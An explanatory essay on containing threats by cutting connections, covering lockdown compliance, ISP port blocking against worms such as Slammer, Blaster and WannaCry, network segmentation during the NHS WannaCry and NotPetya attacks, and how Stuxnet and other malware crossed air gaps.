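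China officially reported about 60,000 deaths in hospital between 8 December and 12 January. In *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in December and January. The estimate is rough, with an interval of 0.71 to 4.43 million. The central figure is about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people, compared with more than 3 per 1,000 from COVID-19 in the United States since 2020.

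On that estimate, the long delay still saved many lives, but China had wasted part of it. In November 2022 about a third of people over 80 had not had two doses of vaccine, and only 40% had had a booster, which older people needed for the Chinese vaccines to protect them well. The government then lifted most restrictions at once, in winter, rather than vaccinating more old people first.

### How security rules erode in organisations

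Employees also lose patience with rules that get in the way of their work. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed staff at two companies and argued that people will put limited effort into security, and beyond that limit will look for ways round the rules even if they accept the reasons for them. Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues (2016), in *Security Fatigue*, interviewed 40 ordinary computer users. Most expressed weariness with security, although the interviewers had not asked whether they were tired of it.

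As with self-isolation, some people break the rules because following them is impractical. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes clinicians who put polystyrene cups over the sensors that would log them out when they stepped away from a computer, because logging in again took time they needed for patients. Studies like this show that workarounds exist and why, but they have no equivalent of the phone data from 2020 to show how quickly compliance declines.

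A firewall, which filters traffic between networks, can also become less effective as administrators approve exceptions. An administrator may open a connection for a project and leave it open after the project ends, because closing it might break something still in use, while leaving it open causes no visible trouble. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 corporate firewalls and found more errors in those with more complex rules. A later study of 84 firewalls found the same. Wool compared different firewalls rather than following each one over time, so this is only indirect evidence that exceptions accumulate. The payment-card industry requires companies to review their firewall rules at least every six months.

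Forgotten exceptions to network restrictions can do more harm than lapses by individuals, because someone who breaks a lockdown one day can stay at home the next, while an open connection lets traffic through until an administrator closes it.

### Planning for a disconnection that lasts months

When adherence erodes gradually, a strict measure has time to work. In March 2020 Britons had cut their contacts by 74%, and a cut of about 62% was enough to bring R below 1. If contacts had then risen as fast as movement did in Italy's red tier, R would have gone back above 1 after about seven weeks. By then, with five or six days between one infection and the next, daily infections would have fallen by roughly four fifths. This is only a rough guide, because movement is not the same as contact, but it suggests that a lockdown should be planned to bring infections down within weeks and then be replaced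 by something easier to sustain, such as contact tracing.

A barrier against arrivals has to last as long as the threat outside, so any gradual weakening matters more. By the delay formula, if exceptions raise leakage from 1% to 8%, a disease that doubles every five days arrives 15 days sooner.

A barrier is easier to maintain if it burdens few people and gives them another way to do what they need to do. The Habsburg line lasted for generations partly because most of the population never had to change its habits, and its guards took turns. Network administrators can provide an approved way to transfer files, so staff have less reason to invent their own. They can also give every exception an expiry date, so a connection closes unless somebody asks to keep it.

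## Can internet providers block a computer worm in time?

Internet providers can rarely block a fast worm in time once it has begun to spread. The Slammer worm of 2003 had infected nearly every vulnerable machine before most providers reacted. A block already in place works much better, but providers can permanently block only services that few customers use across the internet.

### What a provider can block

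A computer can run many internet programs at once, so each packet of data carries a port number showing which program it is for. Web servers usually use port 80, for example, and Windows file sharing uses port 445. Each port belongs to one of two protocols, either TCP, in which two machines first set up a connection, or UDP, in which one machine can send a packet to another without doing so. A basic filter on a provider's router reads the addresses, protocol and port numbers, and drops packets that match a rule, without checking whether they contain a worm. Traffic between two machines in the same office usually doesn't reach the provider.

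Blocking a port also stops some unrelated traffic. A program that contacts a server picks a temporary port number for the reply, and occasionally the provider blocks that number. The network operator John Kristoff (2005), in *BCP for ISP to block worms at PEs and NAS*, warned that some of a colleague's worm filters were bound to drop legitimate traffic. With TCP, a filter can avoid most of this by letting through packets marked as part of an existing connection, but UDP packets have no such mark.

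### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had fixed six months earlier. The whole worm fitted into one UDP packet sent to port 1434. An infected machine did not have to wait for replies, so it could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, on average about 4,000 a second.

The worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

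Many networks blocked UDP port 1434 within an hour. The Slammer worm was well suited to filtering because it was easy to recognise and few people needed that port across the internet. But Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) write in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that filtering "did nothing to limit the worm's spread", because almost every susceptible machine was already infected.

The filters did relieve congestion, which caused most of the harm. According to Kristoff in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), a handful of infected machines filled the entire internet connection of the university where he worked. Many networks were unstable for hours, until more operators had installed filters and disconnected infected machines. If Slammer had been written to erase disks, filters installed after an hour would have been far less useful.

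Even if it had been put up beforehand, a leaky barrier could have done little. According to the delay formula, blocking 99% of arrivals would have delayed the worm by only 56 seconds. Delaying it by the hour that operators needed would have required halving arrivals more than 420 times, which in practice means blocking every packet.

The formula is too pessimistic for a network with very few vulnerable machines, because Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes. At its peak the worm sent 55 million copies a second, enough to reach each internet address about every 78 seconds. A filter that stopped 99% of the copies would have lengthened that interval to just over two hours, so a company with one vulnerable server might have had time to disconnect it. A company with a hundred vulnerable servers would still have expected its first infection after about 78 seconds, and the infected server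 could then have attacked the others from behind the filter.

### Blaster, August 2003

Blaster attacked Windows itself, so it threatened home users as well as companies with database servers. It appeared on 11 August, less than four weeks after Microsoft had released a fix, and infected more than 100,000 machines within a week. In the first few hours, the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes. At that speed, blocking 99% of incoming copies delays the worm by an hour, and a provider that acts the same day can still protect many customers.

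The worm attacked through TCP port 135, which Windows computers use to run procedures on one another. It then sent commands through TCP port 4444 and copied itself to the new machine through UDP port 69. CERT/CC (2003), an American centre that coordinates responses to security problems, warned that the flaw might also be reachable through TCP ports 139 and 445, and many providers blocked several Windows ports at once.

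Mark Segal (2003) reported in *Port blocking last resort in fight against virus* that infections at FCI Broadband had fallen noticeably by the day after it began blocking ports. The only complaint had come from a customer who sold mailboxes on Microsoft's Exchange mail system, and Segal exempted that customer. Bob German (2003) wrote in the same discussion that his company also made exceptions for the few customers who asked, most of whom used Exchange. But a message in *What do you want your ISP to block today?* (2003) objected that many people used the Windows ports legitimately every day, and that a whole industry of outsourced Exchange services depended on them.

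Some customers also had trouble finding out why a service had stopped working. Durron (2003), in *ISP's save the Inet from Blaster?*, reported that parts of four large American networks were dropping traffic to ports 135, 139 and 445, while some of the companies denied it.

Many of these filters stayed in place because Blaster never fully disappeared. In September, Jack Bates explained in *Providers removing blocks on port 135?* (2003) that unblocking the port would let customers who still had Blaster also catch Welchia, a worm that tried to repair the flaw but generated more traffic than Blaster. A year after the outbreak, one monitoring project still recorded Blaster scanning from up to 4,100 addresses a day. By then NTL, Britain's largest cable operator, had extended its block on port 135 to eight more ports, including 445 and 1434, which Slammer used, according to *NTL Blocks Ports To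 Prevent Viruses* (MarkJ, 2004).

*Internet Service Providers* (Dudney, 2003) describes how an Australian provider tried to make permanent blocking less intrusive. Its staff chose ports that attackers often used but customers rarely needed, filtered them on every customer's connection by default, and let customers opt out. They did this instead of the simpler option of blocking only at the edge of the provider's network, which could have let one infected customer infect all the others. When Microsoft announced more flaws like the one Blaster had used, the staff installed the Windows filters at once, before any new worm appeared. At first only two customers opted out.

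So few requests suggest that the filters caused little disruption, though some customers may not have known why a program had stopped working. Dudney does not report how many infections the filters prevented.

Sean Donelan (2003), in *Any actual data to back up blocking Netbios ports?*, was sceptical. He had asked other providers about their experience, and those that filtered Windows ports had suffered about as many incidents as those that did not. Calls to their help desks had not changed much over about six months. His enquiry was informal and lacked comparable groups. Its results do not contradict what Segal saw, because a block on port 135 can stop Blaster and still leave the total number of infections much the same. Most viruses at the time spread through email and the web, on ports that providers could not close.

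### WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to restore them. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows file sharing, which uses TCP port 445. Microsoft had fixed the flaw two months earlier in the versions of Windows it still supported. Europol estimated that WannaCry had infected about 200,000 machines in 150 countries.

By then some providers had been blocking port 445 for more than a decade. Jisc's *Blocking LAN service ports* advises British universities and colleges to block the Windows file-sharing ports at the edge of their networks, because those ports have little legitimate use across the internet. But in 2017 the security company Rapid7 still found about 800,000 Windows machines with file sharing open to anyone on the internet.

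It is hard to say how many more there would have been without the blocks, because home routers also reject most incoming connections, and a scan from outside cannot show whether the router or the provider stopped it. Barry Greene cites WannaCry in a guide that urges the remaining providers to filter such ports. The outbreak shows that port 445 was dangerous, but not how well filtering had worked. A single exposed machine could also let the worm into an organisation, where it could spread without crossing the provider's filters again, as it did in British hospitals.

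Registering a domain name halted the WannaCry worm. Each copy first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the worm's code and registered it on the afternoon of 12 May, hours after the outbreak began. He wanted to track infections and did not know that registering the address would stop them. New copies that could reach the address then shut down without encrypting anything or spreading, but files that were already encrypted stayed that way.

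Cutting connections could therefore make matters worse. If a provider had blocked the domain because malware was contacting it, the worm would have kept spreading among that provider's customers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to make sure their computers could reach the domain. Registering the domain also didn't require thousands of networks to cooperate, but it worked only because the worm's author had included a check for the domain, which another author could leave out.

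### How fast and how widely providers would have to act

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated what it would take to contain a worm like Code-Red. In their model, 360,000 machines were vulnerable, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. They counted the worm as contained if, in 95% of runs, no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

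They compared two methods, at first assuming that every network took part. Blocking all traffic from infected addresses worked only if the networks reacted to each new infection within 20 minutes. Filtering by content, which drops any packet containing a known piece of the worm's code, allowed up to two hours.

The 20-minute limit follows from the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of other machines each infected machine infects. About one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine trying ten addresses a second found a victim about every 20 minutes. If the networks blocked it sooner than that, R was below 1. The same calculation for Slammer gives a limit of about 14 seconds.

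Filtering by content gives providers more time to respond because one description of the worm blocks every copy, including those sent from machines nobody has yet identified as infected. It fails if the worm changes its code with each copy. Encryption has also made filtering harder since 2003, because providers cannot read encrypted traffic.

Moore and colleagues then tested content filtering by only some networks, starting two hours after the outbreak began. The result depended on which networks took part. When customer networks in 75% of the internet's independently run networks filtered their own traffic, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. When just the 40 largest providers filtered everything they carried, it infected fewer than 5%. Large providers carry traffic between other networks, so the ten largest alone could block almost 90% of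 the paths between vulnerable machines.

Even the 100 largest providers together could not keep infections below 18% against a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red, however quickly they reacted. Their filters covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines. If the remaining 1.1% were spread evenly across those machines, each infected machine would still infect another about every three hours, fast enough for a large outbreak within a day.

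### Permanent or emergency blocks?

Permanent blocks have a clear advantage against fast worms because nobody has to detect the worm first. Providers that were already blocking port 445 in 2017 protected customers from WannaCry's scans without knowing the worm was coming. No good trial compares permanent with emergency blocking, so the main argument for permanent blocks is speed.

The case for blocking is strongest for a few ports with little legitimate use across the internet. But malware can switch to ports that stay open. Closing more ports would disrupt more services and still leave the web and email open to attack.

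Blocks can also stay in place after they are no longer needed. Two decades after Slammer, Kristoff monitored about 300 systems around the world for several weeks and saw no copies of the worm, but he still found networks blocking UDP port 1434. At Northwestern University, a harmless request for an internet address got a reply when he sent it from port 1433 but not from 1434. *Port Blocking* (2013), a report by the American technical advisory group BITAG, recommends that providers block ports only when they have no reasonable alternative, publish what they block, offer opt-outs where possible and review their blocks regularly.

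One alternative is to limit traffic rather than block it. After Slammer, Kristoff designed filters for DePaul University in Chicago that limited each 100-megabit connection to 10 megabits per second of UDP traffic to other networks. Ordinary programs almost never needed more, but an infected machine would soon hit the limit and be easy to spot. Such a cap relieves congestion and slows a worm like Slammer but cannot stop it.

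Another approach is to block unwanted connections on each computer, which also protects it from infected neighbours. In 2004 Microsoft began turning on the Windows firewall by default. Kristoff recalls that the number of Windows machines open to remote attack eventually fell dramatically, so providers' filters were not the only reason worms like Blaster declined.

Providers may have carried out a much larger block, of telnet traffic, in January 2026. Telnet is an old, unencrypted way to log in to a computer remotely through TCP port 23. The Mirai malware used it in 2016 to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers. hrbrmstr and Orbie (2026) report in *2026-01-14* that telnet sessions reaching the sensors of GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, fell by 65% within an hour on 14 January and then stayed 59% below their earlier average. Six days later, a security advisory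 revealed a flaw in a common telnet program that let anyone take full control of a machine without a password.

hrbrmstr and Orbie suspect that at least one large North American provider had received advance warning and blocked port 23, but they cannot prove it. The abrupt drop does look like a change to routers. The link to the flaw is weaker, because its discoverer reportedly did not report it until 19 January, five days after the drop.

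If it was a block, it let 41% of sessions through, which would delay a worm by only 1.3 doubling times, or 11 seconds for Slammer and about 12 minutes for Blaster. Sessions from 18 networks, including BT and Cox, stopped, while those from Amazon's cloud rose by 78%, probably because large cloud companies connect directly to many other networks and bypass the long-distance providers. Attackers began to exploit the flaw within a day of the advisory, and their attempts peaked in early February at about 2,600 sessions a day.

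## Does dividing a network stop malware?

Dividing a network can confine malware to the part it first enters, but only if the filters between the parts block every route the malware can use. Shared servers and administrator accounts often leave a route open. In 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya spread widely inside large organisations. Better-divided networks would probably have limited the damage, but this conclusion rests mainly on reasoning and simulation because there are few measurements from real attacks.

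### How segmentation works

In a flat network, every machine can reach every other, so an intruder who controls one machine can attack all the rest directly. Security specialists call spread between machines inside an organisation "lateral movement".

To segment a network, administrators first list the machines and work out which need to communicate. They then group the machines into zones by function, such as payroll, public websites or hospital scanners. They install firewalls between the zones to block all traffic except the connections on an approved list.

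Administrators also need to log in to machines remotely, so the firewalls have to let some logins through. If one administrator account works everywhere, malware that steals its password can log in everywhere. Organisations can limit this by using a separate administrator account for each zone and accepting administrator logins only from a few dedicated machines.

Micro-segmentation divides a network down to single machines. A firewall on each computer permits only the connections that the computer needs for its work. In *Quantifying the mission impact of network-level cyber defensive mitigations*, Wagner, Şahin and colleagues (2017) describe a form that limits traffic between workstations even within the same department.

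### An example with 1,000 machines

If a company has 1,000 machines on a flat, or undivided, network, an infected machine can reach the other 999. Suppose the company divides the network into 20 zones of 50 machines, 19 for office computers and one for servers. Each office computer can still contact two of the servers, which store shared files and check passwords. An infected office computer can now reach only 51 machines directly, the 49 others in its zone and the two servers.

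*How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) proposes measuring segmentation as the share of all pairs of machines that cannot communicate directly. In the example, 26,400 of the 499,500 possible pairs can communicate, so the network is 94.7% segmented. On average, each machine can directly reach about 53 others, which is the number of other machines times the share of permitted pairs (999 × 0.053).

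But malware can also spread in several steps. If it can infect the two shared servers, it can spread from them to every office computer. The table shows how many other machines an infected office computer can infect, directly and in total, assuming every machine is vulnerable unless stated otherwise.

| Network | Directly | In the end |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 999 | 999 |
| 20 zones, shared servers vulnerable | 51 | 999 |
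| 20 zones, shared servers secured against the flaw | 49 | 49 |
| The same, but malware steals an administrator password that works in every zone | 999 | 999 |
| The same, but the stolen password works in only one zone | 49 | 49 |

The fourth row is for firewalls that allow remote administration from any machine. The malware can then spread without exploiting a flaw in the other machines, because it logs in as an administrator would. With micro-segmentation, an infected office computer could contact only the two shared servers, but if those were vulnerable, the malware could still reach every office computer through them.

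Smaller zones also slow malware down. Wagner and colleagues model spread within a zone using a growth rate proportional to the number of machines there. A worm whose infections double every 10 seconds among 1,000 machines would take 200 seconds to double among 50. If infections kept doubling at those rates until no machines were left, the worm would take about 19 minutes to infect the zone, compared with less than two minutes for the whole undivided network. A worm that tries nearby addresses first would slow down less.

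### WannaCry in England's National Health Service

WannaCry reached England's National Health Service (NHS) on 12 May 2017. A private broadband network called N3 connected the NHS's many separate organisations, so the worm could spread through N3 as well as over the public internet. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack had affected at least 80 of 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The worm infected 34 trusts, locking staff out of their devices, along with 595 general practices and eight other organisations.

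The other 46 trusts reported disruption but not infection, although a few of their devices turned out to have the worm. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, because national advice came too late to guide them, and some had disconnected from N3. Others could not get patient records or test results because they shared systems with an infected trust. The National Audit Office does not give numbers for each cause, so we cannot tell how much of the disruption came from precautions.

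NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total, including follow-up appointments, was about 19,494. Five hospitals had to divert emergency patients elsewhere. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put the cost at £92 million, with £19 million for lost patient care and £73 million for IT support. These costs are rough estimates. The £19 million is based on the assumption that the attack disrupted 1% of care for a week, and most of the £73 million is based on assumptions about how much extra IT work each organisation needed.

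Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) used hospital records in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. In the week of the attack, infected trusts had about 6% fewer admissions and cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. The lost activity was worth £5.9 million (95% confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). Deaths in emergency departments did not detectably change, though deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients.

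The £5.9 million figure leaves out general practices and the cost of restoring computers, so it is not a corrected version of the £92 million figure. It may also be too low for the infected trusts, because Ghafur and colleagues compared them with all other trusts, including those that had lost activity by disconnecting.

According to *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), better-secured firewalls facing N3, the NHS's national network, would have protected organisations whether or not they had installed Microsoft's fix. These firewalls separate organisations from each other. Firewalls between zones inside a hospital could also have kept WannaCry from spreading from an office computer to the scanners. Some MRI scanners ran on Windows XP, which the trusts could not update themselves. The National Audit Office says that trusts could have protected these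 machines by isolating them, though staff might then have had to do some tasks by hand.

Segmentation would not have protected vulnerable machines in the same zone as an infected one, or helped a hospital that was waiting for test results from an infected partner. Installing Microsoft's fix would have been enough to protect most of the infected devices, because they ran a version of Windows that the company still supported.

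Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more than the median number of staff, and organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected. This is consistent with the worm spreading further through large flat networks. But a large trust also has more machines through which a worm can enter, so size may matter even where the network is well divided.

### NotPetya

NotPetya began spreading on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry. The attackers, whom the British and American governments later identified as the Russian military, had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Companies that used the program to file taxes in Ukraine received the malware as an update from a supplier they trusted. NotPetya demanded a ransom, but victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying.

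Once inside a company, NotPetya spread in two ways. It used a flaw in Windows file sharing that WannaCry had also used and that many companies had still not fixed. It also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others through ordinary Windows administration tools, so it could infect machines that had the fix.

The drug company Merck said that malware infected about 10,000 of its machines within 90 seconds and about 20,000 within five minutes, according to a 2023 ruling by an American appeals court. If the outbreak started from one machine, the number infected doubled roughly every seven seconds in the first 90 seconds, slightly faster than the Slammer worm and too fast for anyone to disconnect offices by hand. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion when it sued its insurers.

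The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Its chairman said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that M.E.Doc was on a single computer in Maersk's Odesa office, and that this was enough to let the malware in.

Maersk also nearly lost the directory that recorded its users and their access rights. About 150 servers around the world held synchronized copies. According to Greenberg, NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. The link from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria to hand the disk to a colleague, who took it to Britain.

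Segmentation would not have stopped the first infection at either company, because the update came through a connection that both had reason to allow. Firewalls around the Ukrainian offices could have stopped the malware from using the Windows flaw against machines elsewhere. Stopping it from using stolen passwords would also have required separate administrator accounts, or firewalls that refused administrators' logins from ordinary computers.

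The directory servers were harder to protect this way because they had to communicate with one another to keep their copies up to date. Public accounts do not establish how NotPetya reached each of them. An offline backup, which malware cannot reach over any network, would have saved the directory without relying on luck.

### How much does segmentation reduce infections?

American government guidance strongly recommends segmentation, but Dube notes that the guidance relies on experts' judgement to assess how well an organisation has segmented its network. Wagner and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory similarly say that experts seldom base security recommendations in general on tests of real networks, because tests on that scale are often too expensive.

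The laboratory's researchers instead simulated a military centre that plans flights, with attackers spreading between machines while defenders periodically cleaned them. An infected machine held up the planning until somebody restored it, so the researchers could measure delays as well as infections.

Dividing a network into zones gives the defender time, according to Wagner, Şahin and colleagues in *Automatic Generation of Cyber Architectures Optimized for Security, Cost, and Mission Performance*. An attacker has to exploit one more program to enter another zone, and meanwhile the defender can fix flaws and clean machines. But zones cost money to set up and can slow legitimate work, so a network can have too many. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020), which describes another simulation of malware in a divided network, also treats the amount of segmentation as a trade-off.

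Any such model depends on its assumptions about how often attackers find flaws and how quickly defenders respond. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks*, took more of their inputs from observation. They ran WannaCry on isolated virtual machines to estimate how it spreads. They then simulated similar malware on maps of which machines at a large retailer had communicated with each other, one map for each of six network services.

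One of the maps covered 60,825 machines that used a remote-login service. The average machine had communicated with only 11 others, so if the retailer had blocked every connection not on the map, the network would have been 99.98% segmented by Dube's measure. Simulated malware that could spread only along the mapped connections still infected about 97% of the machines, because a few machines were connected to very many others and most pairs were only two or three steps apart.

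So malware can spread almost everywhere in a network even when nearly all pairs of machines are blocked from communicating. In the same simulation, securing the 50 best-connected machines cut infections from 97% to 1%. The researchers tested something closer to ordinary segmentation on the map of web traffic. They split the connections of the 50 busiest machines between those machines and new ones, and secured the links between clusters of machines. Infections fell to 11%.

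These reductions are probably larger than a company would achieve in practice. Chernikova and colleagues assumed that the malware could never infect a secured machine. They also left out machines with very few connections, which would have been harder to reach. On a flat network, a worm can attack machines that have never communicated with the infected one, so securing the 50 busiest would help much less.

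In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (2021), Basta, Ikram and colleagues report that micro-segmentation improved a network's exposure and robustness scores by 60 to 90%. The scores are calculated from a map of the network and the possible paths of attack, so the percentages don't measure how many fewer machines would be infected. One of the researchers worked for ditno, a network-security company, so the figure is partly a vendor's.

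Dube's review of the research describes simulations, laboratory tests and case studies, but no comparison of infections at companies that did and did not segment their networks. Insurers could help make this comparison, because they often ask applicants about segmentation and later see which of them make claims. But applicants who answer yes may have anything from one firewall to full micro-segmentation. Companies that segment well probably also install fixes faster and keep better backups, so a lower rate of claims would not show that segmentation was the cause.

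### Why segmentation is often incomplete

Wagner and colleagues point out in their study of network design that many organisations do not know which machines their work depends on. An administrator who blocks a connection may discover only afterwards that a payroll system or a hospital laboratory needed it. Lists of machines are also often out of date, and an administrator cannot put a machine in the right zone without knowing it exists.

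Mergers can undo earlier segmentation. When two companies join their networks, they may open broad connections so that staff can work together, and then take years to close them. Some NHS trusts told the National Audit Office that combining IT systems after a merger was difficult. Old equipment also makes it harder to keep a network divided, especially if only the manufacturer can change it. Firewalls accumulate exceptions that nobody removes.

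Segmentation also has to compete for money and attention. Smart reports that 190 inspections of NHS trusts found that most needed to invest in their networks, including in segmentation. According to Greenberg, IT managers at Maersk warned in 2016 that the network was not divided well enough. Maersk approved and funded a redesign but did not judge the executives responsible on whether it happened, and the redesign made little progress before NotPetya.

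Even a company that has finished dividing its network may find it hard to check the result. Dube shows that testing 97 random pairs of machines is enough to estimate the share of pairs that can communicate to within 10 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. This is an easy way to notice that a network is becoming less divided. But if none of the 97 pairs can communicate, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%, on Dube's assumptions. In a network of 1,000 machines, that would be about 7,500 pairs.

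## How does malware cross an air gap?

Malware usually crosses an air gap on something a person carries, such as a USB drive, a laptop or a file meant for a piece of equipment. Air-gapped systems have no network connection to the outside, but people still have to carry files or devices in and out of most of them. The systems need software updates, managers want data from them, and the engineers who maintain them often bring their own computers.

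The best-documented example is Stuxnet, a worm that reached the controls of an Iranian nuclear plant. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it.

### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

The plant at Natanz, in central Iran, enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. Slightly enriched uranium can fuel a power station, and highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the centrifuges. The controllers had no internet connection, and engineers programmed them from Windows computers, often laptops.

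The attackers used at least two versions of Stuxnet. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, date the older one to November 2007 or earlier. It spread only through project files, which engineers use to set up controllers, so somebody had to bring an infected file or computer to the plant. The 2009 version could also copy itself to USB drives and across local networks. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, suggests that the attackers added this ability because they could no longer infect authorised staff's computers directly.

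In a dossier published in February 2011, the American security company Symantec traced the later version back to its first victims. Each copy of the worm recorded the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 copies, Symantec reconstructed about 12,000 infections, all stemming from ten initial infections between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, later identified the five as Iranian industrial firms.

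Langner argues that contractors brought the worm into Natanz. They had weaker security than the plant, and sooner or later they would connect their laptops and USB drives to its most important systems. Symantec also considered a contractor or an insider likely, but called its reconstruction speculation. No public evidence identifies the laptop or drive that carried the worm in.

Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported in *Revealed* that the attackers had help from an Iranian engineer, recruited by the Dutch intelligence service, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic. According to Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility*, he either installed the worm from a USB drive or infected the computer of another engineer, who unknowingly spread it.

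In 2024 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant named a different man, the engineer Erik van Sabben, and reported that he had installed a water pump carrying the malware. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* quotes Langner's objection that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet. Both accounts depend on unnamed sources and differ on who the recruit was, so the route remains uncertain. Delivery by an insider is most plausible for the older version, which could not spread by itself to computers that lacked the engineering software.

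Once inside a local network, the later version could spread without an internet connection. When two infected computers were on the same network, the older copy of the worm updated itself from the newer one. A single infected laptop could therefore bring an update to machines the attackers could not reach. The worm also carried everything it needed for the sabotage, so it did not need further instructions.

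### How much damage did Stuxnet do?

The older version of Stuxnet was designed to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and the later version to change their speed. The later version ran them too fast for about 15 minutes, then about a month later slowed them down and sped them up again. Langner believes the attackers wanted the centrifuges to wear out early so that Iranian engineers would blame their own equipment.

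*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimated the damage from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspection reports. It found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, or up to about 220 centrifuges in three months at a plant of that size.

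The worm's code also contained a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, almost exactly that of the Iranian centrifuges. This is strong evidence that the attackers were targeting those centrifuges, but weaker evidence that they damaged them. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls that Stuxnet attacked, and they could not rule out a batch of badly made centrifuges as the cause of any damage. In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", without giving a figure.

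Albright and colleagues estimated how many centrifuges Iran had replaced, and suggested Stuxnet only as a possible cause. Later accounts often say that Stuxnet destroyed more than a thousand centrifuges. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), for example, cites Albright and colleagues for this claim.

Estimates of Stuxnet's effect on the nuclear programme vary even more. Langner thinks it set the programme back by two years, though he accepts that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This growth does not contradict Langner's estimate, since the stockpile might have grown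 faster without Stuxnet, but the worm clearly did not stop enrichment for long. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges.

### How Stuxnet spread to the rest of the world

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran. The count included only computers that could contact the attackers' servers, so it left out those behind working air gaps.

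Stuxnet spread only through shared files, USB drives and local networks, whereas Slammer attacked random internet addresses. A copy of Stuxnet on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers. But Langner thinks contractors carried the worm to their other customers. Some companies also joined distant offices into one private network over the internet, so the worm could move between continents without leaving what it treated as a local network.

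The infections Symantec traced began at five organisations outside Natanz, so Stuxnet could have spread abroad without escaping from the plant. In a popular account, a programming error let the worm escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller and later to the internet. Langner rejects this account because infected controllers held only the sabotage code and could not pass on the worm. Symantec's records are better evidence against it, because the laptop could have caught the worm from another computer in the plant.

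The version of Stuxnet that spread most widely probably didn't break the centrifuges, because Iran had already removed the broken ones by the time that version appeared in March 2010. Symantec attributes 69% of the infections it traced to that version.

The attackers could not have stopped the worm, because they had no way to send commands to the isolated controllers and Stuxnet had no function for removing its sabotage code from them. In August 2010 Iran blocked the servers the attackers used to monitor and update the worm, and from then on it ran on its own.

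### Other crossings

In 2008 a worm called agent.btz spread through American military networks, including classified ones kept separate from the internet. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote two years later that it came from a USB drive plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. A presentation from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel, repeats a well-known story that somebody left the drive in a car park. Lynn's account did not include this. The Washington Post later reported another theory, that somebody used a drive in an infected computer at an internet café and then in a classified machine. The clean-up took about a year, and the Pentagon banned USB drives for more than a year.

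Some systems are less isolated than their operators believe. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, even though the operator's firewall blocked the port it used. The worm bypassed the firewall through a contractor's direct line to the operator's business network, then spread to the plant's network. Davis-Besse never had a true air gap, but its staff had relied on the firewall as if no other route existed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a safety display was unavailable for nearly five hours and the plant's process computer for about six. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and the staff had analogue instruments that the worm could not affect.

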